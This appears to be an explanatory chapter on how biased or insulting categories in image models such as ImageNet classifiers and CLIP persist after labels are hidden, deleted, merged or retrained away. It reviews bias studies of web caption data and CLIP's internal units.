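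| Pictures of "basketball" | With a Black person | With a white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin color. ResNet-101 classified all the pictures of Black people as "basketball" and gave the others different labels. In a similar error, the network often labeled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball".

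They weren't sure why this happened, but suggested that Black people might be more common in "basketball" than in the other categories. This is plausible because the loss compares each category with all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that Black people appear in 5% of the pictures in other categories and white people in 25%. Black people would then be 10.6 times as common in "basketball" as elsewhere, and white people only 2.2 times. A network can reduce its loss by treating the presence of a Black person as much stronger evidence of basketball than the presence of a white person, even though the two groups are almost equally common within the category.

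If this explanation is right, balancing the people within each category, as Yang and colleagues proposed for ImageNet, would not be enough. Curators would have to compare the categories with one another, including those for objects.

The evidence is limited because Stock and Cisse inspected only a selection of prototypes and criticisms, chose the paired photographs themselves, and studied a network that is now old. Still, the network's predictions for the paired photographs are hard to explain if it ignored skin color. ImageNet-1k has no category for race and only three for people, and the label "basketball" is inoffensive, so someone reviewing the category names would have found nothing to remove.

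## Whether a category survives the removal of its label

A developer who wants to remove a category such as "failure" can hide the output from users, delete the category's weights from the final layer, merge the label with another and retrain the model, or delete both the label and its pictures before retraining. Some of these options change much more of the system than others. Renaming the label changes nothing in a classifier that trains on index numbers.

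| Intervention | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | What users see | All of the model's weights |
| Delete the category's weights | The final layer | The representation of every picture |
| Merge the label and retrain | The whole network | The pictures |
| Delete the pictures and retrain | The whole network and its training data | Similar pictures under other labels |

### Hiding the output

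In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized, stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a test of the app with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the pictures included all of them. Apple's photo app couldn't find them either, but both apps could find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans.

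A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labeling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label, at least for a while, because people seldom need software to label a gorilla. This is a good argument for hiding the label, but it doesn't establish whether the model still confuses Black people with apes. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then distinguish the two and were protecting their reputations.

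The reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures that resemble a photo. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla. Its "visual matches" for the gorilla, however, were photos of other gorillas, so the system behind Lens evidently still placed gorillas close together even without the name.

The harm came from an error in applying the category "gorilla", not from the category itself. Two former Google employees blamed the error on too few photos of Black people in the training data. Hiding the label keeps that error out of one app, but similar confusions have appeared in other products. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google fixed the problem before release. *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues,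 2022) mentions that in 2021 Facebook's software asked people who had watched a newspaper's video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about primates". These products may not have shared a model with Google Photos, but a company that only hides a label still has to look for the same confusion in its other products.

Google gave a different reason for removing gender labels. In early 2020 it stopped Cloud Vision, a service that adds descriptive tags to customers' pictures, from labeling people "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes its explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and its promise to return neutral labels such as "person" instead. Barlas and colleagues sent the same 597 portraits to the service in 2018 and 2021. The service used seven tags for gender or age in 2018 and none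 in 2021. The tag "person" had also disappeared, despite Google's promise. The number of clothing tags had risen from one to 11, and a new tag had appeared for cornrows, a hairstyle with racial associations.

Nobody outside Google can tell from the tags alone whether the company hid the outputs, deleted their weights or retrained the model. A model retrained without gender labels might still separate most men from most women in its representation, because tags for clothing and hairstyles depend on some of the same visual information.

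### Deleting the category's weights

Deleting a category's weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$ is more thorough than hiding its output, because nobody can bring the category back by changing a setting. But the deletion leaves the representation $h(x)$ unchanged and affects only the probabilities. If the deleted category had the probability $p_k$, each remaining category $j$ now gets

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_k}.$$

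Suppose the classifier gave the child in sunglasses a probability of 0.5 for "failure", 0.3 for "unfortunate person" and 0.2 for "child". Deleting "failure" and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.6 for "unfortunate person" and 0.4 for "child", so the most probable label is still an insult.

Because $h(x)$ is unchanged, a linear probe can still recover the category. The old classifier preferred "failure" to "child" whenever

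$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot h(x) + (b_k - b_j)$$

was positive, and this is itself a linear probe. So there is at least one probe that separates the two categories as well as the old classifier did, and someone with enough labeled pictures can usually find one about as good.

Sometimes a person can recover the deleted weights without any pictures. During training, the loss changes with each category's weights $w_c$ at the rate $(p_c - y_c)\,h(x)$. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the values of $y_c$, so these rates add up to zero across the categories. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of all the categories' weights. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls that sum toward zero. After long training,

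$$w_k \approx -\sum_{c \neq k} w_c.$$

In the earlier example with three categories, "failure", "child" and "skier" had the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If a developer deletes the weights for "failure", anyone can add the other two sets, reverse the signs and get $(1, 0)$ back. This calculation doesn't work for every training method. If the developer deleted all 2,674 categories that the ImageNet team removed, the calculation would give only the sum of the deleted weights.

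### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe can succeed just because the representation contains many numbers. If a representation has 768 numbers, the probe can normally split any 769 pictures into any two groups, even random ones. It would separate 300 pictures of "failure" from 300 others perfectly, whatever the network had learned. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on pictures they didn't use to fit it.

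Even on new pictures, a probe may succeed by piecing a category together from unrelated features. Researchers can check for this with a control task, a meaningless task of the same form. For example, they might choose ten of ImageNet's kinds of people at random and train the same kind of probe to recognize them as a single category.

Suppose the probe for "failure" is right 80% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. If the control probe scores 78%, a probe could probably learn almost any category from this representation, so the result for "failure" means little. If the control probe scores 55%, "failure" is unusually easy to pick out, but researchers would still need a comparison model to tell whether the labels are the reason.

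Neither check shows that the model uses the distinction. Suppose a representation has three numbers, the third is high for pictures from "failure" and low for all others, and every remaining category gives the third number a weight of zero. A probe would be right every time, yet setting that number to zero for every picture would not change any output. More generally, moving $h(x)$ by an amount $t$ in the probe's direction $v$ changes the score of category $j$ by $t\,(w_j \cdot v)$. To find out whether a model uses a distinction, researchers have to change the representation in this way and see whether the outputs change.

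Information that one classifier ignores can still matter when another developer reuses the network, because the new final layer may give that information a large weight.

### Merging labels and retraining

Retraining a network on merged labels changes the representation itself, because the loss no longer rewards separating the merged categories. Under complete neural collapse, the network would represent all examples from those categories as a single point.

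*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) tested how well a network can still distinguish categories after their labels are merged. The paper used WordNet's hierarchy to merge the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k into 127 broader ones, and trained AlexNet from scratch on the same pictures with the new labels. It then guessed each picture's original category by finding the pictures closest to it in the network's representation and looking up their original labels. For categories that had disappeared in the merger, the guesses were only about 15% less accurate than with a network trained on the original labels. For example, the network could match a picture of a macaque to other macaques, although it had never trained on "macaque" as a separate label.

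Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged CIFAR-10's ten categories into five by pairing ones that look nothing alike, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained the network ResNet-18 until it had fully learned the five labels. They then used a clustering program to divide the network's representations within each pair into two groups. The program had to be given the number of categories in each pair, but it did not use the original labels. A linear probe fitted to these groups identified the ten original categories in new pictures with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The two categories in a pair remained distinct even after the network had gone through the training pictures 1,000 times.

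The result doesn't hold for every network or every way of merging categories. An older design called VGG did not show the same hidden structure. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained ResNet-18 on the 20 broad groups that come with CIFAR-100, the network did not separate bicycles from motorcycles, or crabs from lobsters. It did separate buses, pickup trucks and trains from the bicycles and motorcycles, though all five had the same label. Categories also separated much better when they were merged at random, presumably because the members of each group looked less alike.

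A network trained on merged labels can also learn the old distinctions later fairly easily. Wang and Cottrell trained AlexNet on their 308 everyday categories, then on all 1,000. The correct category was then among its top five answers for 82.1% of the test pictures, compared with 81.2% for a network trained equally long on the 1,000 categories alone.

Some developers want finer categories to survive. *Grafit* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) combined broad labels with a training objective borrowed from methods that learn without labels, which made it easier to retrieve pictures from categories narrower than the labels. Developers who use such methods for ordinary reasons, such as better image search, could also preserve distinctions that a dataset's curators had tried to remove.

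These experiments mostly concern animals and objects, but they suggest what would happen if curators merged "failure" into "person". A retrained network would probably still place the "failure" pictures fairly close together if many of them showed worn clothes. If the pictures had nothing visual in common, the grouping should disappear, because it depended only on the label. Merging is therefore most effective for categories that never had a visual basis, which include many of the most objectionable ones.

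### Deleting the pictures and retraining

A developer who deletes a category's pictures can still teach the model that category later. Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet-1k category that also appears in PASCAL, a smaller dataset for locating objects in pictures. They trained AlexNet on the remaining 771 of the 1,000 categories, fine-tuned it on PASCAL and measured its precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

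| Training before PASCAL | Score on PASCAL |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 ImageNet categories | 58.3 |
| The 771 categories not in PASCAL | 57.8 |
| 127 merged categories | 55.5 |
| Places, a dataset of scenes | 53.8 |
| None (random starting weights) | 41.3 |

The missing categories made almost no difference, which shows that the network had learned nearly all the visual features it needed from other pictures. Because Huh and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pictures of the missing categories, the result doesn't show that it had already grouped those pictures by category.

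Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) collected *PASS*, a dataset with no labels and no pictures of people. After fine-tuning, networks pretrained on it performed about as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet, even at human pose estimation, the task of locating a person's joints in a picture. A network can't learn stereotypes about people's appearance from a dataset with no people in it, though fine-tuning can still introduce them.

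### Keeping the pictures and dropping every label

Developers can also keep the pictures of people and train without any labels. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two networks trained this way on ImageNet-1k's pictures. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel in a picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to match altered versions of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recolored one.

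To look for stereotypes, they adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the original, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and psychologists treat a faster response as a sign of a stronger association. Steed and Caliskan replaced speed with closeness in the representation. For each picture $w$ they calculated

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b),$$

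where $A$ and $B$ are two sets of pictures, such as pictures of careers and of family life. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then compared two groups of pictures, $X$ and $Y$, such as men and women. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}.$$

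Here is an invented example with two pictures of men and two of women.

| Picture | Average cosine with career pictures | Average cosine with family pictures | Difference $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Man 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Woman 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Woman 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The men's average is 0.15 and the women's is −0.05, a gap of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four differences is about 0.129, so $d$ is about 1.55. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

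But there are only six ways to divide four pictures into two pairs, so even a perfect separation like this one would occur by chance one time in six. Steed and Caliskan calculate significance the same way, by rearranging the pictures into every possible grouping and counting how often the gap is larger.

The effect size also doesn't measure the absolute strength of an association. If every difference in the table were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and $d$ would still be 1.55. A developer could greatly weaken an association without changing the test's result.

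Steed and Caliskan repeated 15 tests that psychologists had used on people. In eight, at least one of the networks showed a significant association in the same direction as people's.

| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
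| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| European Americans with pleasant things, African Americans with unpleasant | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

Steed and Caliskan counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. This standard is lenient, but 15 tests on each of two networks should produce only about three false positives, and they found at least 13 significant results. All eight associations also meet the usual 5% standard in at least one network.

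The individual results are less certain. The test for weapons used only six pictures of people from each group, and the two networks gave different results for skin color although both were trained on the same pictures. The choice of layer also matters. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's representation from near the middle of the network, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the right layer depends on the model and how it was trained.

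Even so, the networks can't have learned these associations from category labels, because they trained without any. Deleting every label in ImageNet-1k would leave the associations in place. They probably come from how people appear in photographs on the web, for instance if more men than women appear in suits and offices. The label scheme still had an indirect influence, because ImageNet's builders searched for pictures category by category, and a different list of categories would have produced a different collection.

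### Effects that outlast fine-tuning

Few developers can retrain a large model from scratch, so many will hope that fine-tuning on their own data removes any effects of the old labels. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) give a reason to doubt that it will. They randomly split ImageNet-1k's categories into two halves of 500, trained a network on one half, then copied some of its layers into a new network and trained that on the other half.

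After 450,000 steps of further training, the new networks were still an average of 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on the second half. Networks trained only on the second half for just as long didn't show this improvement. Having trained on the first 500 categories still helped in this case, even though those categories were no longer among the outputs.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that harmful biases from pretraining, including pretraining on ImageNet, can also persist after fine-tuning, even when the developer has explicitly removed the bias from the new data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied misleading correlations with a sensitive attribute and the underrepresentation of a group. They also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases,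 but they could correct these with relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data.

The two findings are compatible, because data without a bias may still lack the examples needed to correct it. Suppose one number in a pretrained network's representation is high both for basketballs and for Black people, which would fit the errors that Stock and Cisse found in ResNet-101. A developer fine-tunes the network to recognize sports equipment, using product photos with no people in them, so her data has no racial bias. Training will still give this number a large weight, because it detects basketballs well and the data has no photos of people that would reduce the weight. When a user later uploads a photo of a Black woman holding a tennis racket, the model may answer "basketball".

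If the developer adds photos of Black people with tennis rackets and hockey sticks, the old association produces errors during training, and correcting those errors weakens the association. New data should therefore overwrite a bias if enough of the new examples contradict it.

To choose those cases, the developer has to know which association to look for. If someone deleted the output "failure" from the model before she downloaded it, she has no reason to collect photographs of successful people in worn clothes. Deleting a label without documenting it can make the remaining bias harder to correct.

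### A visual grouping and an insult

If a probe recovers the category "failure" from a model that has no output for it, the probe has found a group of pictures that the network represents similarly. The label was insulting because it applied a demeaning word to the people in those pictures. An ordinary image classifier's representation contains no words, so a researcher who finds the group could just as well call it "people in worn clothes", which would be more accurate if worn clothes are what the pictures share.

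A grouping can harm people even if it has no name. Steed and Caliskan mention HireVue, whose software used computer vision and language models to assess job candidates' video interviews. Suppose an employer fine-tunes a pretrained model on its past hiring decisions, and those decisions were slightly unfair to people who looked poor. If the model already represents such people similarly, it can learn the employer's prejudice from fewer examples. The candidates it rejects would have a stronger complaint than the child labelled "failure" in ImageNet, though they would never see that word.

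Removing every such grouping would be a mistake, because many are useful. A charity might want to find pictures of damaged clothing, and a zoo needs software that can recognize a gorilla. The important questions are which decisions depend on the grouping and whether it leads to errors about particular people.

Some categories, such as WordNet's slurs for Germans, are little more than an insult and have no visual content of their own. Merging such a category's label into the neutral one and retraining should remove nearly all of the category from the model.

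### Comparing the two versions of ImageNet

The most direct way to measure the effect of ImageNet's cleanup would be to train the same network on the 2011 and 2021 versions. Comparing published models is less informative because they usually differ in design and training as well as data. A good experiment would also need two more datasets to separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures.

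| Training data | Pictures from the deleted categories | Their labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 version | Kept | Original |
| 2011 version, merged | Kept | "Person" |
| 2021 version | Deleted | None |
| 2021 version, refilled | Replaced with as many new pictures of other things | Labels for those things |

Before training, researchers would set aside some pictures from each deleted category for testing. They would also have to find the 25,593 pictures that stayed in the 2021 version under other labels and remove them from the last two datasets. They would then train the network several times on each dataset, since even runs on the same data differ somewhat.

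They could then fit the same probes, with control tasks, to all the networks and run the same association tests. A difference in results between the first two datasets would come from the labels, because the pictures are identical. A difference between the second and third would come from the pictures or the smaller amount of data, and results from the refilled version would help to distinguish these causes.

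Judging by the experiments with merged labels, a probe could probably recover the deleted category "ancient", which contains pictures of artifacts, from all four networks. The result for the category "failure" is harder to predict. If a probe found it much more easily in the first network than in the second, the first network would have learned from the label itself to recognize a kind of person who isn't identifiable from the pictures alone.

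## Web captions as labels

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captions instead of numbered categories, so its users can type in whatever categories they want. If someone types "failure", CLIP computes how well each picture fits the word. Developers therefore can't remove "failure" by deleting an output, as they can with an ImageNet classifier.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. They argue that a fixed list of categories limits what a model can learn, and that ordinary language covers much more.

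### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers $u$, and the other turns a text into a list $v$ of the same length. The software scales both lists so that $u \cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between them. In each training step, CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption. Picture $i$ and caption $j$ get the score

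$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a small number that CLIP also adjusts during training. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for choosing the right caption for a picture, and the second is the loss for choosing the right picture for a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to choose each picture's caption from 32,768 candidates.

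Here is an invented batch of two pairs, with $\tau = 0.1$. The numbers are cosines.

| | "Robbery suspect leaves court" | "Bride leaves church" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a man (first caption) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of a woman (second caption) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The man's photo has scores of 3 and 2, so its own caption gets a probability of 0.73. The woman's photo has scores of 2.5 and 3, and its own caption gets 0.62. Choosing a photo for each caption gives the same two probabilities in the opposite order, and the loss is 0.39. With the captions held still, training pushes the man's photo in the direction

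$$v_1 - (0.73\,v_1 + 0.27\,v_2) = 0.27\,(v_1 - v_2),$$

toward the robbery caption and away from the wedding caption. This is the rule for an ordinary classifier, with captions in place of the categories' weights. But CLIP also adjusts the network that reads text, so the words "robbery suspect" move toward the photo of the man.

One pair has little effect, but repeated pairings add up. If a model could fit its training data perfectly, and the other captions in each batch were a random sample, the loss would be lowest when

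$$s(x, t) = \log \frac{P(x, t)}{P(x)\,P(t)} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $P(x, t)$ is how often a picture of kind $x$ comes with text $t$, and $P(x)$ and $P(t)$ are how often each occurs overall. The fraction is 1 if the two occur together as often as chance would predict, and 2 if they occur together twice as often. Suppose half the photos in a collection show men and half show women, but men appear in 80% of those with "suspect" in the caption. The fraction is then 1.6 for men and 0.4 for women. If the model had no other information about a photo, it would associate the word four times as strongly with men as with women. This would happen whether or not the captions were fair, because the loss depends only on how often words and pictures occur together.

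Caption writers, not editors, decided that "suspect" should be a category and which people belonged in it, usually without knowing that anyone would train a model on their captions. Editors still had some influence on CLIP through the search terms used to collect its data. To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 search terms, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. Most of the terms came from Wikipedia, but the team also added every WordNet synset not already on the list. They used the synsets only to find pairs, and CLIP trained on the full text that came with each picture.

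### Labeling 200 million people

OpenAI did not publish its 400 million image-caption pairs, so researchers usually study LAION-400M, a public dataset of about the same size. Its captions are alt text, which website owners add to pictures mainly for search engines and for people who can't see them. The dataset doesn't record who appears in the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added that information to test whether biases in the captions predict biases in models.

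Girrbach and colleagues' copy of the dataset had about 376 million pairs, because some links no longer worked. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, leaving 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. A person who checked 200 pictures found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

To label gender, three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, sorted 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". A smaller classifier was then trained on 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, although two out of three were enough for some "mixed" boxes. This classifier labeled the whole dataset. On test pictures, it agreed with the models' labels 97.2% of the time.

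They labeled race and ethnicity in a similar way, with seven categories and "unclear". They first searched the captions for related countries and other terms to find examples for each category, so the caption writers also influenced what the classifier learned to recognize as Middle Eastern or Latino. The classifier was right on 87.4% of the test pictures. Two people then labeled 648 pictures independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.654, and the classifier's agreement with them averaged 0.638. The classifier therefore did about as well as a person, but people often disagree about a stranger's race.

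About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women. White people appeared in 28%, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes. Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar" and "fugitive", and compared each group's share of the pictures with matching captions to its share of the whole dataset.

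| Group, as perceived by the classifier | Presence with crime words, compared with expected |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages give the fraction in the formula above, which is 3.06 for people perceived as Middle Eastern and 0.78 for white people. A model given no other information would therefore favor crime words almost four times as strongly for the first group. The association depends on relative frequency, as with ImageNet's "basketball", and not on total counts. In total, white people probably appear with crime words about twice as often as Black people do, because there are so many more pictures of them.

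The counts do not show whether the person pictured is the one accused of a crime. The list of crime words includes "prosecution" and "acquittal", so some of the pictures may show lawyers or people whom a court has cleared. It also includes "battery", which more often refers to a power source. These ambiguities are unlikely to explain a figure as large as 206%, but the smaller differences are less certain.

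The captions' tone followed a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues used a program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Among the non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. The share was highest, at 40%, for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

### Predicting a model's bias from its captions

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether such patterns in the captions carry over into models. They took two lists of words that can describe people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept the words that are in WordNet and appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share with women.

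They then used a version of the association test that Steed and Caliskan used to measure how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, and fitted a straight line to predict the second number from the first. For the longer list, with 2,261 words, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures of men and women they used. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the shorter list, which has more adjectives and other general words that often appear in captions of things other than people.

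Girrbach and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. For each word, they had two versions of the model generate 100 pictures of a person and counted how many showed women. The same counts from LAION-400M accounted for 64% and 63% of the variation in the two versions' results, although both versions had trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset that they expected to be similar.

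If captions with "sailor" mostly come with pictures of men, CLIP will probably place the word nearer to men, and Stable Diffusion will probably draw a man. A straight line through simple counts predicts this bias surprisingly well for such complicated models. Curved lines improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the bias that the counts don't explain comes from indirect links. For instance, if "sailor" often appears with "captain", a bias in one word could spread to the other.

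The 60 to 70% figure measures how well the counts predict differences between words, not how much of the bias in any particular word the captions cause. The study is correlational, since nobody changed the captions and trained a new model. The captions could plausibly cause the bias, because the contrastive loss rewards this kind of association. But other web datasets probably contain similar stereotypes, and counts from one of them might predict the models' biases nearly as well. To test whether the captions are the cause, researchers would have to train the same model on the original captions and on a rebalanced set, which Girrbach and colleagues leave to future work.

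The data did not support a conclusion about race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The figures for crime words therefore describe the dataset, and the study does not show that models learned those associations from it.

Girrbach and colleagues also created labels of their own. To study what a model learns from data without such labels, they used a classifier to sort 200 million people into two genders and seven races. They acknowledge that the classifier can only record how someone looks to others, that the seven categories mix skin color with geography, and that using two genders contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets. They share the labels only on request and with conditions on their use, which is sensible because other people could use the labels to train a system that classifies strangers by race.

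Earlier audits probably needed some categories to measure bias, and auditors still use much the same ones. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses two genders and seven races because earlier studies did, and acknowledges the limitations. An audit with these categories can miss how a model treats people who fall outside them.

### Choosing labels at the time of use

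Anyone who uses CLIP as a classifier has to give it a list of labels. CLIP converts the picture and each label into numbers, then picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The list serves the same purpose as ImageNet's label scheme, but the user can write it in a minute and no one needs to review it.

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues tested how much the list of possible labels affects CLIP's classifications. They had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces labeled by race, gender and age. The list had 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the faces and 14.4% of Black people's faces. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of men's faces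 and 9.8% of women's.

Young people had some of the highest rates of both crime-related and non-human labels, and the list had no label for them. Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list and repeated the test. Radford and colleagues also report this experiment and give the share of faces at each age that received either kind of label.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
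| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |

Adding "child" to the list of possible labels removed almost nine tenths of the insulting labels CLIP gave to photos of young children, without any change to the model. Suppose CLIP gives a boy's photo a probability of 0.40 for "suspicious person" and 0.35 for "Latino man". If "child" fits the photo twice as well as "suspicious person", adding it changes the probabilities to 0.44 for "child", 0.22 for "suspicious person" and 0.19 for "Latino man". The boy now gets a harmless label, but CLIP still places his photo closer to "suspicious person" than to "Latino man", so he will get the insulting label again whenever a user leaves out "child".

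CLIP users can add a missing label, which ImageNet's annotators could not do. However, they first have to notice that it is missing, and in the test, adults still got demeaning labels about as often after a label was added.

The results by race also depend on the list. White faces got crime labels most often, at 24.9%, followed by Indian faces at 24.4%. Black faces got them 16.4% of the time and East Asian faces 1.3%. Girrbach and colleagues say their counts of crime words confirm these findings, but the racial groups rank quite differently in the two sets of results. One possible reason is that caption writers seldom mention that someone is white. CLIP might then match white faces only weakly to labels such as "white man", making a crime label more likely to be the best match. This would not explain the rate for Indian faces.

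Agarwal and colleagues also had CLIP label photographs of members of the US Congress. When they accepted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the most likely ones for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Choosing the higher threshold hides these associations from users without removing them from the model.

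Some of the errors, such as labeling people as apes, are avoidable. When *DataComp* (2023) repeated the test on newer CLIP-style models, the models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group.

### Single units for terrorism and immigration

A model that learns from captions can associate a group of people with an idea that isn't visible in a photograph. Goh, Olah and colleagues found examples inside CLIP's image network (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). They studied the network's units, each of which computes one number in a layer, by looking at the pictures that raised each unit's number most, using software to generate pictures that would raise it further, and showing the network pictures of printed words.

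One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, the printed word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. CLIP learns to connect them because it trains on captions, where people use the same word for the animal and the comic book hero. A unit in an ordinary ImageNet classifier might respond to spiders, but the training labels would not link them to Spider-Man.

Other units reflect contested associations. According to OpenAI's account of the work, a unit for the Middle East is associated with terrorism, a unit for immigration responds to Latin America, and another unit responds to dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also compared the network's responses to pictures of printed words, after subtracting the average response to 10,000 English words. Of the words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. A unit for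 mental illness responds to "therapy" and "depression", and also to "psycho".

These units are the clearest sign that captions can teach a model a judgment along with a category. An ordinary classifier's representation contains no words, but CLIP places the insult near the pictures, so anyone can type it in and find the people the model associates with it.

Goh and colleagues caution that a unit for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. A unit that responds to hate speech, for example, might help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that rejects it. Deleting a unit also may not remove the concept. CLIP can often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city and think the information is spread over several units. Most of the units they studied closely also respond to more than one thing. An East Africa unit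 responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its moderate responses, which are more common, mostly depend on the ethnicity of the people shown.

They also found that CLIP, like DINOv2, roughly reproduces ImageNet's hierarchy without having trained on it, with units for birds, dogs and string instruments. WordNet supplied some of the search terms used to collect CLIP's data, but not the links between them.

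OpenAI predicted, but did not show, that the harmful associations would persist whether developers fine-tuned CLIP or used it unchanged. The prediction fits the experiments in which biases from pretraining remained after fine-tuning on data that did not contradict them.

### Whether more data helps

A larger dataset balances out random errors in captions, but not a stereotype that is common across the web. The larger dataset will contain more examples of the stereotype, and the fraction in the formula will stay about the same.

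The captions can also get worse as a dataset grows. LAION-2B-en has about 2 billion English image-caption pairs, five times as many as LAION-400M. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared the two datasets and models trained on them. Hateful content was nearly 12% more frequent in the larger dataset's text, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which supported the research. The average probability of "criminal" for photographs of Black men rose from 0.22 with training on LAION-400M to 0.65 with training on LAION-2B-en.

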